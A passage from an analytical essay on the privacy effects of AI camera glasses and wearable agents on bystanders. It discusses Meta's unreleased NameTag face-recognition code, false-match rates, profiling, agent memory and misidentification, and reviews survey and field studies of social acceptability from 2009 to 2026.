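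Meta is right that no wearer could use NameTag, so it is not known to have harmed any bystander. But the three models were already on customers' phones, so Meta's statement that nothing had shipped is true only of a working feature. Meta's assurance about a central database also leaves the main question open. The list of faces would have been on each phone, but the code allowed Meta to send updates to it, and Meta declined to tell WIRED whether it had already created the face profiles.

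The answer to that question determines what sort of product NameTag would have been. If it recognised only people the wearer had already met and chosen to add, it would mostly be a memory aid, and a great help to someone who is blind or can't remember faces. If it used public social media profiles, it would let millions of wearers do what the Harvard students did. Meta's preparations don't settle which it had in mind. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reports that Meta held a licence to test software from Rank One Computing, which sells face recognition to police forces and the military. The licence allowed up to 10 million face templates, far more than the number of people any wearer has met, but this was a limit in a test licence and need not reflect a plan.

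EPIC's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* (2026) notes that in April, before WIRED found the code, more than 70 advocacy groups had demanded that Meta drop NameTag because it would let stalkers and abusers identify strangers. The groups were warning about people the system would recognise, but the pending folder would have affected everyone else. Even if the woman who walked past the bakery window had no social media accounts and was on nobody's list, the wearer's phone would have made a faceprint of her and kept it. If her face had been added to the list a month later, the software could in principle have put her name on the earlier picture. Meta would not tell WIRED how long the app would keep such data or whether it would ever send it to Meta's servers.

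### Five wrong names a day

Face recognition also gives people the wrong names. The software scores how similar two faceprints are and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. The *false-match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that produce a match.

If a wearer's glasses capture 500 faces in a day, which is easy in a city, and the software compares each one with a list of 10,000 people on the phone, it makes 5 million comparisons. At one false match per million comparisons, it would produce about five wrong names a day.

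The result depends heavily on the length of the list, as the next table shows for the same 500 faces and false-match rate.

| People on the list | Comparisons a day | Expected false matches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (friends and colleagues) | 100,000 | 0.1, or one every ten days |
| 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 5 |
| 10,000,000 (the ceiling in the Rank One licence) | 5,000,000,000 | 5,000, or ten for every face |

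With a list of 10 million, almost every stranger would resemble somebody on it closely enough for the software to give them that person's name. Bringing the errors back down to five a day would require a false-match rate of one in a billion. Raising the match threshold would reduce false matches, but the software would also miss more of the people it was supposed to recognise, especially in poor light or from the side.

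The wearer sees only the matches, so five errors among 500 faces can make up a large share of the alerts. If ten of the 500 people really are on the list of 10,000 and the software recognises them all, the wearer gets about fifteen alerts. A third of them are wrong, and the wearer can't tell which from the alerts themselves.

The software's errors won't be spread evenly. If a shop assistant looks like someone on the list of people the software recognizes, it may give him the same wrong name every time the wearer visits. If many wearers have the same list, their devices may all make the same mistake, and he wouldn't know why some of his customers had become unfriendly.

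### From a name to a profile

A name is useful mainly for finding other information about someone. *Profiling* means combining separate facts about a person into a picture that none of them gives alone. A woman's workplace, her running club's weekly schedule and her home address may each be harmless on a public page, but a stranger who combines them can work out where she will be on Tuesday evening and which way she will walk home.

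People have already used both steps on others without their knowledge. The Harvard students used their software to get from a face to an address and relatives. One of the VisionClaw researchers, while walking across campus, used a name in an email to look up a colleague's publications and grant history. Some commenters on the pick-up videos did the same by hand for women they had never met.

Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, said that a determined person could already trace a stranger from a courtroom or a bar through Facebook and Instagram, but that glasses would make it "instant" and "automatic". His example was a person sitting in court and identifying the witnesses. The effort of searching used to protect people such as witnesses, who have to appear in public and say things that may anger others in the room. Previously, few of those others could have found a witness's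 address before she left the building.

These searches do not always leave their subjects worse off. A colleague may be pleased that someone has read her papers before a meeting, and a woman on a first date might reasonably want to know whether the man has a record of violence. Both searches start from a name that the other person gave willingly or that came with an appointment. How the searcher got the name seems a better test of whether a search is acceptable than whether the facts were public, because almost all of the facts in these cases were public.

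### What software guesses

Inference can expose facts that appear nowhere online. For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about what *vision-language models*, AI models that take in both images and text, could work out from their photos and videos. Fourteen talked about location and activities, thirteen about age and gender, seven about income, five about occupation and five about education.

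One participant had shown a model a photo of a pigeon, and it named the street. Another said a model got the province right but later failed on the city. A third said a model had mistaken them for an engineer. Eleven of the seventeen participants expressed or implied doubts about how reliably models could judge things like income and occupation. Participants thought these guesses were based on indirect clues such as furniture, clothes and the kinds of places people filmed.

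The interviews don't measure accuracy, because they record only what users noticed, and users notice startling successes more than dull failures. Some of the successes may not have been inferences from the image. One participant sent a photo of themselves, got back a name and a location, and suspected that the app had read other data on the phone. The participants had also chosen which of their own pictures to upload. A camera worn on the face captures blurred, partial views of strangers, which should make guessing harder, but an agent that listens through lunch also has half an hour of speech to use.

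Even an accurate model would often be wrong when it flags a rare condition. Suppose software tries to detect pregnancy in 100 women, three of whom are pregnant. If it identifies all three and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, a developer could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate, but about five of the eight women it flags wouldn't be pregnant.

The friend in the bakery can therefore be harmed in two ways. If she is pregnant, a correct guess takes away her choice of when to tell people. If she isn't, a wrong guess may lead the man to act on a false belief about her. A more accurate model would make the second harm less likely but the first more likely.

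### What the agent keeps

Some of these records already exist, including the conversation and the summary of a colleague's career that VisionClaw's wearers saved. NameTag would have added strangers' faces in its pending folder, but it never ran.

The agent's memory makes a small exposure larger because the wearer can return to it for a new purpose. Suppose a friend jokingly complains to the wearer about her manager over lunch in March. By November the wearer may be working at the same company, and asking the agent about the manager could bring up her exact words without the joking tone. People have always repeated what their friends told them, but listeners forget most of a conversation, and the friend can deny or explain a half-remembered remark much more easily than a transcript.

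A bystander could ask the wearer to delete a note of what she said, and he might well agree. But VisionClaw's agent keeps notes, logs and past conversations, so deleting the note might leave the same words in a log and would not remove any summary the agent had already made from them. She also depends on the wearer's discretion and security, which she did not choose. Stored notes can reach people he never meant to share them with, for example if a thief gets into his account or the other side in a lawsuit demands his records.

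### Acting about someone and acting on someone

A wearable agent can, for example, save what a bystander said, look her up, post a clip of her or report her to somebody. It can also contact her directly, such as by sending her a message. The evidence for these acts varies.

| Act | When the bystander finds out | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Saving what she said | Probably never | Observed: a VisionClaw wearer told the agent to keep a casual conversation |
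| Looking her up | If the wearer lets it slip | Observed: by name with VisionClaw, and by face in the Harvard demonstration |
| Posting a clip of her | When she, or someone she knows, comes across it | Observed when men posted the clips themselves; an agent choosing and posting them is foreseen |
| Reporting her to an employer or the authorities | When there are consequences | Foreseen: privacy advocates fear that face recognition in consumer glasses would help immigration agents |
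| Sending her a message, an invitation or a call | At once | Agents on glasses already send messages for their wearers; one contacting a stranger because the camera recognised her is foreseen |

Bystanders can more easily contest an agent's actions when those actions reach them. A woman who receives an unexpected invitation knows that something has happened and usually who is behind it, so she can decline and complain to the wearer. If the agent runs an unwelcome search about her, she gets no notice and can't complain, so designers who rely on complaints would have little reason to restrict such searches.

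A wearable agent can silently report a bystander to an immigration office. Officers may visit him weeks later, and he may never learn that the report came from a pair of glasses. Some reports are justified. A wearer who sees an assault should call the police, and an agent that helps her do so quickly is valuable. The harmful reports are those about the wrong person and those that nobody would have bothered to make if it had taken ten minutes.

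### When the agent has the wrong name

Suppose the software mistakes the shop assistant for Daniel, a former colleague on the wearer's list. If it only alerts the wearer, the wearer says "Hello, Daniel", the assistant points to his badge, and the error lasts a few seconds.

Now suppose the wearer has told his agent to brief him on anyone it recognises. It searches for Daniel and finds a news report that he was convicted of fraud last year. It reads this out and saves a note that Daniel works at the bakery. The wearer says nothing to Daniel, because people don't usually confront a shop assistant about a conviction. He pays in cash and warns his friend not to hand over her card. That evening the agent, which also has instructions to keep up with old colleagues, sends Daniel a message saying it was nice to see him at his new job.

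There are now two victims. The assistant has been wrongly linked to another man's conviction, and Daniel has received a baffling message and is listed in someone's records with a job he doesn't have. If a real employer has just hired him, the note could cause further trouble.

Each step the agent took made the mistake harder to catch. The software gave a similarity score, which showed that the match was uncertain, but the search used only the name. The search results were accurate, so a wearer who checked them would find a real news report about a real person named Daniel and might become more confident in the match. The note then recorded the match as a fact, which the agent could use for the message without looking at the face again.

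VisionClaw averaged 3.2 tool runs per request. If a wearer's agent did the same for each of the five wrong names in the earlier calculation, it would carry out about sixteen operations a day concerning the wrong person. VisionClaw's wearers had to ask for each task, which would limit the number of operations. A standing instruction like the one in the example would remove that limit. Meta's Muse can already schedule work for later, when the wearer may not be paying attention.

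Agents could also reduce these errors. An agent with a camera could read the shop assistant's badge, see that the name isn't Daniel, and drop the match, which face recognition alone can't do. It could also check whether Daniel lives in the same city. But most of these checks would protect the shop assistant from a false accusation by gathering more information about him.

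## Social acceptability and how bystanders react to camera wearables

Whether people keep wearing camera glasses depends partly on how others react, and those reactions depend on what bystanders notice and believe about the device.

### Two judgements

In 2018 sixteen researchers and practitioners met to discuss what "social acceptability" means for new technology, because few people in their field had tried to define it. *What is (Un)Acceptable?* (Koelle, Olsson and colleagues, 2019) describes two judgements. Wearers judge how comfortable they feel using the device in front of others, and onlookers judge whether using it looks normal or stands out. These judgements can differ, so a person wearing camera glasses might feel at ease while a friend is embarrassed, or feel ridiculous when nobody has noticed the glasses.

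An onlooker's approval of a device is evidence about privacy only when the onlooker knows what the device is doing. If onlookers judge a device by whether it stands out, they will most readily accept the best-disguised camera.

Koelle and colleagues also separate *acceptance*, how people have actually received a technology, from *acceptability*, a forecast of how they could receive it. They treat acceptance as a matter of degree that changes over time, and a community may tolerate, accept or even appreciate a technology. Resignation belongs on the list too. People who accept a device have no objection to it, those who tolerate it would rather it weren't there but don't mind enough to act, and those who are resigned do mind but have concluded that objecting is pointless.

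*In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) found acceptance, tolerance and resignation among customers interviewed in Seattle cafés. One man said he was "consciously sharing just by being present". A lawyer found street cameras "a bit Big Brother" but said that society accepts them. Others wanted wearers to ask before recording but felt helpless to make that happen. Counting complaints would not distinguish these people. The difference matters for bystanders because those who tolerate a device may stop tolerating it when it starts to do more, and those who are resigned to it have not given permission.

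Engineers have some reason not to distinguish between these attitudes. Gao and colleagues list social acceptability, along with energy use and delay, as a constraint on everyday use of smart glasses, and anyone trying to overcome that constraint may be content with any attitude that keeps people wearing the glasses.

### Early field studies

*Encountering SenseCam* (Nguyen, Marcu and colleagues, 2009), an early study of reactions to a worn camera, looked at how people in two North American and two European locations responded to the idea of SenseCam recording them in real situations. The study used *paratyping*. As Denning and colleagues describe the method, volunteers stand in for the researchers and hand short questionnaires to people they have just dealt with, who post them back.

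With paratyping, researchers can ask people about an encounter they have just had, which they can't do with an ordinary survey. But it reaches only people who dealt with the volunteer and then returned a form, so it misses passersby. Denning and colleagues add that Nguyen's team presented the camera mainly as an aid for people with poor memory or eyesight, which may have made the answers more favorable, since few people want to object to a disabled person's memory aid.

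Denning and colleagues did fieldwork in eight Seattle cafés in the spring and summer of 2013. One researcher sat among the customers while the other came in wearing video glasses with a dummy camera attached, ordered and sat down to work. The first researcher then approached people who had reacted to the glasses or had probably seen them. Over twelve sessions, they interviewed 31 people, and only four refused.

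Eleven of the 31 people had not particularly noticed the glasses, even though the researchers had mostly picked people likely to have seen them. When asked how they felt about being near such a device, sixteen were indifferent, twelve were negative and one was positive, with six people expressing more than one of these feelings. Ten thought recording with glasses was much like recording with a phone, and eight thought it was different. Sixteen said glasses record more subtly. Seventeen wanted wearers to ask permission first, though some of them doubted this was practical.

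Most people's answers depended on where they were, and many considered what they were doing and who was wearing the glasses. A retired marine biologist said he would look the wearer over and wouldn't mind "if he just looks like Joe Schmuck". A dancer trusted individuals more than companies or governments, while an IT manager worried more about individuals because they aren't held to the same standards as the police. A 55-year-old teacher mimed a man going around taking pictures of "hot girls". A decade later, men began posting the pick-up videos that the University of Sydney researchers collected.

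These numbers are too small to show how common each attitude was, and Denning and colleagues warn against reading them that way. They also left out people who were deep in conversation, to avoid interrupting them, which excluded the customers with the most to lose from a nearby microphone.

Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras*, studied the wearers. For a week, 36 students at Indiana University wore smartphones on bright red lanyards. The phones took a photo every five minutes from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m., and each lanyard had a sticker to notify people that photography was in progress. The students could pause the camera or delete the last hour's pictures. They also carried cards with instructions for bystanders who wanted their images removed, but no bystander used one.

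The researchers were surprised by how little trouble the cameras caused. None of the students reported a conflict, and 26 said that bystanders showed positive interest. One roommate avoided a student all week, several students got curious stares, and one class voted to allow the camera.

Bystanders may have been less accepting than this suggests. Twenty-four students said that nobody had asked them to pause or switch off the device, so up to twelve did get such a request within a week. Half of the requests came in class or at work. All of these reports came from the wearers, who couldn't know what people thought but didn't say. Sixty-one per cent of the students agreed that a wearer needs bystanders' consent in private spaces. For public spaces, 40 per cent agreed and 46 per cent disagreed.

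Hoyle and colleagues suggest that people reacted more mildly than in the Seattle cafés because a phone on a lanyard seemed less obtrusive than glasses. The sticker may also have helped, since people could read what the device was doing and how often. Researchers who ran a similar study on a British campus, with an even more obvious camera, found fewer bystander reactions than in Indiana. That fits the idea that people mind a camera less when it is plainly a camera, although British reserve could also explain the result.

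In 2015 researchers compared smart glasses, which they called data glasses, with smartphones and other familiar devices. In a focus group with seven people and then a study with 38, they asked how wearers and their peers saw particular uses, and scored the acceptability of each. This is better than asking whether people accept smart glasses in general, because opinions can depend on the situation. Most of the customers in Seattle, for example, would have objected in a changing room, but many didn't mind in a café.

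### Google Glass

Worn cameras caused arguments before they were a consumer product. Denning and colleagues cite Steve Mann, a pioneer of wearable computing, who reported in 2012 that an employee at a Paris McDonald's had assaulted him over the device he was wearing. Google Glass brought the argument to a much larger public in 2013. The small glass prism in front of one eye made it easy to distinguish from ordinary eyewear.

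The market research firm GfK had people try Google Glass. Its *googleglass but what are people going to say* (2014) reports that one father took the device off at the paddling pools in his local park, without waiting for anyone to complain, because he feared raising a few parents' eyebrows, and that none of the testers dared to wear it into a public toilet. Another tester heard someone say "weirdo" and couldn't tell whether it was about the glasses.

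People coined the word "Glasshole" for inconsiderate users of Google Glass, but by August 2014 GfK found that they increasingly used it for anyone who owned the glasses. Google had published a list of dos and don'ts to prevent this kind of reputation, but good manners couldn't protect individual wearers once onlookers judged them for wearing the device, before they had done anything.

Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015. Bystanders' objections may not have been the only reason, since Glass also cost $1,500 and did little that a phone couldn't do. GfK's stories come from a handful of testers, and the customers Denning and colleagues interviewed in Seattle during the controversy were more often indifferent than hostile. The backlash does show that wearers restrain themselves when they expect disapproval, and that they can expect it only if others can recognise the device.

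### Six scenes in China

The most detailed comparison of wearers and bystanders is a survey that Wang and colleagues ran in China, in which 293 people answered as bystanders and 232 as wearers. Everyone first saw pictures of camera glasses and an explanation of how they work. They then read six short scenes of someone using the glasses, in random order, and rated each one on seven-point scales.

The table lists the scenes and shows how much more concerned the bystanders were than the wearers.

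| Scene | Who else is there | Extra concern among bystanders, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Filming a travel video on a street | Travel companions | 0.51 |
| Shopping in a mall | Strangers | 0.72 |
| Recording a meeting | Colleagues | No significant difference |
| Seeing a doctor in a hospital | Strangers | No significant difference |
| Filming at a private party | Friends | 0.79 |
| Recording a workout in a gym | Strangers | 0.42 |

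Across all six scenes, bystanders' concern averaged 5.07 and wearers' averaged 4.59. Bystanders worried most in the gym (5.46) and the hospital (5.26), but wearers worried there too, so the two groups differed little or not at all in those scenes. They differed most at the party, where wearers may assume that friends don't mind. Wearers rated recording as reasonable in every scene, from 5.92 on the street to 4.17 in the gym, barely above the midpoint of the scale.

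Bystanders and wearers disagreed most about what the wearer should do when the scene was a gym. Bystanders there wanted more control over sharing than wearers would give, by 1.04 points. They also wanted to know more about what the wearer was recording (0.98) and cared more about giving consent first (0.81) and getting a warning (0.71). Averaged over all the scenes, the groups clearly differed only on sharing and prior consent. Both demands would require the wearer to give something up, whereas explaining what the glasses are for takes only a sentence.

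Wang and colleagues also asked bystanders what they would do. Depending on the scene, 52 to 80 per cent said they would avoid the camera, with the highest share in the mall. Between 26 and 51 per cent would ask the wearer to stop, and 31 to 39 per cent would ask for the footage to be deleted. At most 13 per cent would make a formal complaint. Between 10 and 15 per cent would do nothing, except at work, where 35 per cent would. Wang and colleagues suspect that people find it harder to resist at work.

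Among bystanders, 77 per cent thought that wearers would protect others out of moral responsibility, and 43 per cent thought they would do so because the law required it. Among wearers, the figures were 62 and 39 per cent.

Several features of the survey make the gap between wearers and bystanders harder to interpret. Only 23 per cent of the "wearers" had ever used such glasses. The rest were potential users, whom the researchers found through enthusiast groups and brand forums, while the bystanders came from university mailing lists. The questions also differed, with bystanders rating worry about their own privacy and wearers rating worry about affecting other people. Most people probably worry more about themselves, whether or not they wear such glasses. The overall gap of 0.48 points is also modest, roughly a quarter of the usual spread in the answers.

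The figures for avoiding the camera describe what people said they would do in an eight-minute survey. Respondents had been told that there was a camera, but in a real mall many people wouldn't know there was one.

Wang and colleagues also reported that wearers who were more familiar with the glasses were less worried, whereas bystanders' concern stayed high at every level of familiarity. Later in the paper, though, they describe bystanders' concern as declining gradually. The matter is hard to settle because only about thirteen of the 293 bystanders had ever used camera glasses.

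The survey also asked each person only once. People who are relaxed about cameras are more likely to buy the glasses and keep wearing them, which would make experienced wearers look calmer even if nobody had changed their mind. Wang and colleagues offer "privacy resignation" as one explanation for bystanders' steady demands for information and protection, meaning that people get used to the risk and put up with it because they feel powerless, but still want the same protections.

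### Polls in the United States and Germany

The *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026) presents a July 2026 online survey of 1,096 American adults by Security.org, a website that reviews security products. Seventy-two per cent of respondents (78 per cent of women and 65 per cent of men) were at least somewhat worried about someone secretly recording them in public. Sixty per cent distrusted the manufacturers' handling of video and data, and 85 per cent favoured a law requiring glasses to show when they are recording.

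Five per cent of those surveyed said they owned glasses with a camera, which Security.org scales up to 13.4 million Americans. That is hard to believe, since only about 15 million AI glasses shipped worldwide from 2024 to mid-2026. People who join online survey panels may be unusually keen on gadgets, or some may have counted glasses that only play music. If the panel leans towards gadget lovers, the country could be more worried than the poll suggests.

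Only 8 per cent said that smart glasses had changed how they behave in public, even though 72 per cent worry and majorities in China said they would avoid the camera. Part of the explanation is that people can't avoid glasses they don't notice, and only 20 per cent of Americans were very confident that they could recognise smart glasses on someone in public. A few people described large changes, such as dressing more conservatively or wearing masks in crowds, and one woman said that the sense of being watched was making her "increasingly agoraphobic".

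A German poll from the same summer is probably more representative, because the industry association Bitkom commissioned telephone interviews with 1,164 people. *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (Bitkom, 2026) reports that 76 per cent did not want others to record them with smart glasses and 62 per cent would not let a wearer into their home. Yet 43 per cent were interested in wearing such glasses themselves, including 15 per cent who had already tried them.

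These percentages add up to more than a hundred, so at least 19 per cent of Germans would like to wear the glasses but would not like anyone else to record them with a pair. Some of them may be less inconsistent than they look, since Bitkom's question described glasses that present virtual or spoken content and did not mention a camera. Someone could reasonably want glasses that read directions aloud and still object to being filmed.

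Germany and China differed less than might be expected, given how differently they regulate privacy. Researchers elsewhere have begun to test reactions to particular functions. Perera, Pantidi and Regenbrecht (2026), for instance, had people in a New Zealand café wear glasses with working face recognition. Their paper, *Why Do You Know That About Me?*, favoured systems based on consent and an equal exchange of information.

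### The backlash of 2026

The stories about intimate footage in Nairobi, covertly filmed women and hidden face-recognition code all broke between January and June 2026. By 10 July, Bell (2026) was reporting in *The Meta Glasses Backlash Is Changing How (Or If) People Use Them* that online criticism had started to affect whether and how owners wore their glasses.

Security.org's survey, which ran the following week, included 103 owners of the glasses. Of these, 20 per cent had drawn a negative reaction while wearing them in public and 36 per cent had turned off a feature for privacy reasons, though some may have been protecting their own privacy rather than that of bystanders. Owners have made much less effort to tell people nearby that they are recording. Only 4 per cent always do, 23 per cent rarely do and another 23 per cent never do. The owners weren't a representative sample, but people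 tend to overstate their good manners in surveys, so the true figures are unlikely to be much better.

Privacy concerns also put people off buying smart glasses. Among Americans who were unlikely to buy them, 56 per cent gave privacy as a reason, second only to price at 67 per cent. Institutions have started to react too. In July, New York barred recording-capable eyewear from all its courthouses.

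Ray-Ban sales have held up much better than those of Google Glass and kept growing through the bad publicity. One reason may be that the new frames protect wearers from both disapproval and suspicion. The father at the paddling pool took off his Glass because every parent could see it. He could have kept Ray-Bans on, and the parents would have had no more say than before.

### Whether people get used to it

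Optimists expect people to accept camera wearables as they accepted earlier cameras. Langheinrich et al. (2014) compared lifelogging cameras with the Kodak camera, which unsettled ideas of what was socially acceptable more than a century ago and led people to think about a right to privacy. Camera phones caused similar alarm in the early 2000s, when some gyms and swimming pools banned them, and most people now carry one. Some of the Seattle customers expected glasses to become accepted too. A 23-year-old philosophy student thought that even the rule against filming in bathrooms was "only a matter of socialization", and a scientist expected people to be "clued in" once the glasses became popular.

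The history of camera phones is weaker evidence than it seems that people will get used to camera glasses. People got used to phones that contain cameras, but they never got used to a stranger pointing one at them in a changing room. That norm survived because others could see the phone go up and object, so people learned when it was rude. Camera glasses remove that visible gesture. As they spread, bystanders may learn that any pair of glasses could be recording, but they still won't be able to tell which pair is, or when.

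Young people have grown up with cameras and are the most confident about spotting smart glasses, but they are not consistently calmer about them. In Germany, 71 per cent of people under 30 don't want others to record them with smart glasses, against 79 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The pattern is reversed in the United States, where adults under 30 were about twice as likely as adults in general to have changed their behaviour because of the glasses. Among Americans unlikely to buy a pair, the youngest were also the most likely to give privacy as a reason. Familiarity seems to make people better informed about what the glasses do, which is as likely to alarm them as to reassure them.

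No study has asked the same bystanders the same questions over several years, so nobody can yet show which way opinion is moving. The difference between the twelve negative reactions among 31 people in Seattle in 2013 and the 76 per cent in Germany in 2026 does not show that attitudes have hardened, because Denning and colleagues asked how people felt about being near a wearer, while Bitkom asked whether they wanted that wearer to record them.

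People will most likely stop minding the glasses themselves but continue to mind secret recording. Sales figures and complaint counts could then look like acceptance even if many bystanders were merely resigned. One way to distinguish acceptance from resignation is to ask people whether they would use an effective way to refuse being recorded. Of the 18 people in Seattle who gave a clear answer, 12 were interested in a device that could stop others from recording them. One of them, a 32-year-old dancer and graduate student, was relaxed about the man in the glasses because she trusted "the average Joe", but she still said "absolutely" to the blocking device, to use against "the cameras everywhere else".

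## Whether people object more to identification and action than to recording

Most of the reactions described so far were to a camera. Liu and colleagues suspected that people would feel differently about an agent that searches for them. A testable version of this suspicion is that, with the same device, wearer and scene, people nearby will object more if they know the device can identify them, infer facts about them or act on what it captures than if they know it only records.

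People may object to identifying, inferring and acting to different degrees, so a finding about one may not hold for the others. A study comparing them has to keep the scene the same, because people's answers depend heavily on where they are and who is with them. Wang and colleagues varied the place and the company in their survey, but not what the glasses could do.

The earlier argument that acting differs in kind from recording is about whether people *ought* to object more to it, not whether they do. Attitudes are still somewhat relevant to that question, since an objection that nearly everyone shares is good evidence of the kind of norm that contextual integrity starts from.

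### Before and after people learn what the camera extracts

One way to test the hypothesis is to ask people about a camera before and after telling them what its software does. Lee, Sato and colleagues (2020) did this in *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind*, with a camera that tells blind wearers who is walking towards them.

In the online version, 180 Americans watched a video of a blind person walking down a corridor with a camera. Half saw a sports camera strapped to the head, and half saw smart glasses. They rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). A second video then showed what the wearer could hear about a passer-by, such as distance, age, gender, ethnicity, hair colour and, for people the system recognised, a name. Participants then rated some of the statements again.

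After the first video, people mildly agreed that it was fine for anyone to use such a camera in public (average 1.0). Agreement fell significantly after the second video. The number who felt uncomfortable about blind people using it rose from 38 to 50, but this change was not statistically significant.

In the in-person version, 40 people on a university campus each walked down a 20-metre corridor past a blind person wearing a working prototype. They knew a camera would record them, but not that the person coming towards them was wearing one. After watching the video of what the system extracts, they became significantly less happy about anyone using it and significantly more uncomfortable about blind people using it. One participant at first strongly agreed that anyone could use it because "it doesn't cause any inconvenience to others", but after the video moderately disagreed and worried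 about misuse of personal information.

This is good evidence that learning about the software makes some people object more, but the effects were modest and may have other explanations. No comparison group watched a second video that didn't mention the software, so some of the change may come from thinking about the camera for longer. The video also revealed every function at once, so it is unclear whether the names, the ethnicity or the number of attributes bothered people.

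The change was larger when the camera was hard to see. Only 16 per cent of the people who saw the smart glasses found the camera easy to notice, compared with 87 per cent of those who saw the sports camera. The smart-glasses group also agreed more strongly that the second video had changed their minds. Lee and colleagues suggest that people resent finding out about a camera after it has filmed them. If so, people may react worse to today's glasses than to a bulky prototype with the same software.

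### Being named

O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*, came closest to testing the whole hypothesis. They asked 102 people to imagine a stranger nearby using an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer images on the wearer's view. The headset and the stranger stayed the same across eleven uses, which included running an app that used the camera, running one that used the microphone, identifying people, estimating their emotions and altering how they looked to the wearer.

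About three quarters of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about being identified, and concern was similarly high about software that infers personal characteristics, emotions or physical state. Most respondents already knew that headsets could identify people, so surprise probably doesn't explain their concern about identification. It may explain some of their concern about software inferring emotions, since more than half had not known that this was possible.

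The order of the questions weakens the comparison with a plain camera. Everyone rated the camera first and the microphone second, and then saw the other uses in random order. By the end, about 55 per cent felt more uncomfortable about the technology than when they started, so some of the extra concern about identification may be discomfort that built up as they answered. The camera question also described an app "generally using" the camera, which sounds milder than a stranger filming you. The respondents came mainly from online groups for augmented-reality enthusiasts, and four fifths were under 35.

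Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Did you know this camera tracks your mood?*, questioned people in real places so that they had less to imagine. For ten days, 123 people in the Pittsburgh area carried a phone app that detected when they visited somewhere such as a shop, gym or library. The app described a camera system that the place might plausibly have and asked whether they would allow it, covering 2,328 scenarios in all. Every scenario involved a camera on the premises, but the software varied. The cameras were fixed and belonged to businesses and institutions, so there was no wearer to blame or trust.

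| What the software does | Does it identify individuals? | Odds of refusal compared with a plain surveillance camera |
|---|---|---|
| Counts people | No | No significant difference |
| Detects petty crime | No | No significant difference |
| Looks for known criminals | Yes | Significantly higher |
| Lets a face replace an ID card | Yes | 5.5 times |
| Chooses advertisements | In some scenarios | At least 6 times |
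| Predicts how productive workers are | Yes | 23.5 times |
| Predicts health | Yes | 29 times |

These are ratios of odds, so they look larger than the change in people's answers. Nearly 70 per cent of answers would have allowed plain surveillance, but barely 20 per cent would have allowed productivity prediction. Refusals rose from just over 30 per cent to about 80 per cent, roughly two and a half times as many.

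The security results fit the hypothesis well. All three kinds of security camera serve the same broad purpose, but people refused significantly more often only when the software recognised individuals. The advertising results don't fit, because it made little difference whether the system identified shoppers or treated them anonymously. People were also more likely to refuse advertisements based on features such as race than ones aimed at them personally, and three of the ten interviewees saw the anonymous version as profiling.

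Acceptance also depends on who learns the name. In the online part of Lee and colleagues' study, more than 85 per cent were happy for the system to name them to a blind person they knew. More than half objected if they didn't know the wearer, though over 30 per cent still accepted it. A sighted friend would recognise them anyway, so the software only gives a blind friend the same information. The people in the corridor were even more opposed to being named to strangers than those who had only seen the video.

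### Being guessed about

The Pittsburgh participants objected most to predictions about work and health. People usually choose when to reveal such information, but an employer or insurer could also use the predictions against them. One participant, asked about health predictions, disliked "sharing data with health insurance companies". The study doesn't show how much participants objected to the prediction itself and how much to the company receiving it.

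Even when thinking about an individual wearer, Lee and colleagues' participants disliked some guesses more than others. The attributes they most wanted left out were ethnicity, facial expression and age. Nearly half of the online group and 36 per cent of the in-person group did not want the system to report their facial expressions. In general, people approved less as the system detected more attributes.

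In Zhang and colleagues' *Through Their Eyes* interviews, five of seventeen participants described fear, shock or a sense of violation at seeing software guess correctly about them. The participant whose street a model had named from a photo of a pigeon called it "a complete privacy leak". Eight worried that models could help someone identify and expose them, and one of the eight was afraid mainly because ordinary people would be able to do it too. But these participants had chosen to upload their own pictures, and nobody asked them to compare a guess with a recording, so the interviews don't show whether inference upsets people more than being filmed.

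Ma and colleagues found similar worries in 5,053 public comments about the Looki L1, 2,711 in English and 2,342 in Chinese. People posted the comments on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, between August and December 2025. The researchers used software to group the comments by topic, then read a sample from each group. They conclude that people worried about being recorded and also about how the AI might summarise events, infer intentions and reconstruct memories.

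That is the most direct support for the hypothesis from a product that people can buy, but it is thin. None of the comments that Ma and colleagues quote mentions inferred intentions. The paper doesn't count the comments in each theme, so the worry could come from hundreds of people or a handful. The commenters were also self-selected, and many were probably reacting to whatever the video had emphasised. Nobody knows what the same people would have written about a Looki with no AI.

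### When recording is the worse part

Some evidence suggests that people object much more to being recorded than to being detected, which is nearly the reverse of the hypothesis. After walking down the corridor, Lee and colleagues' participants rated their discomfort with a camera that records them at 1.0 on average, on the uncomfortable side of neutral. The average was −1.9 for a camera that uses their image once to detect them and doesn't keep it. The online group leaned the same way. However, participants gave these ratings before learning what the software extracts, so they may have imagined something simpler than a system that reports their age and ethnicity.

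O'Hagan and colleagues' respondents also objected strongly to *volumetric capture*, which means recording someone in three dimensions so that the wearer can view or reuse the likeness later. It was one of the uses that worried roughly three quarters of them, and more than 80 per cent wanted strangers' headsets not to capture them this way by default. Volumetric capture is only a detailed recording, and doesn't identify people or infer anything about them.

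Many worries about the Looki also concerned lasting records. English-speaking commenters imagined its recordings being used as evidence in quarrels between partners, friends or colleagues. A dashcam also produces evidence, so this worry doesn't depend on AI, though a searchable archive makes it worse. Others feared that a thief or hacker would get hold of the wearer's "whole life".

The hypothesis may therefore make the wrong distinction. If people mind footage being kept, a device that identifies a passer-by and immediately deletes the data might bother them less than a camera that films him and saves the clip. The Pittsburgh results give some reason to doubt this, because how long a business kept its footage had no significant effect on refusals, while the purpose had a large effect. Those results may not apply to wearables, however, since people may trust a library to guard its recordings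 more than they trust a stranger wearing smart glasses.

### Nobody has tested an agent that acts

No published experiment, even from 2025 or 2026, appears to have compared how people react to a wearable that records them with how they react to one that messages them, reports them or changes their calendar. The closest results come from systems that change what the wearer sees.

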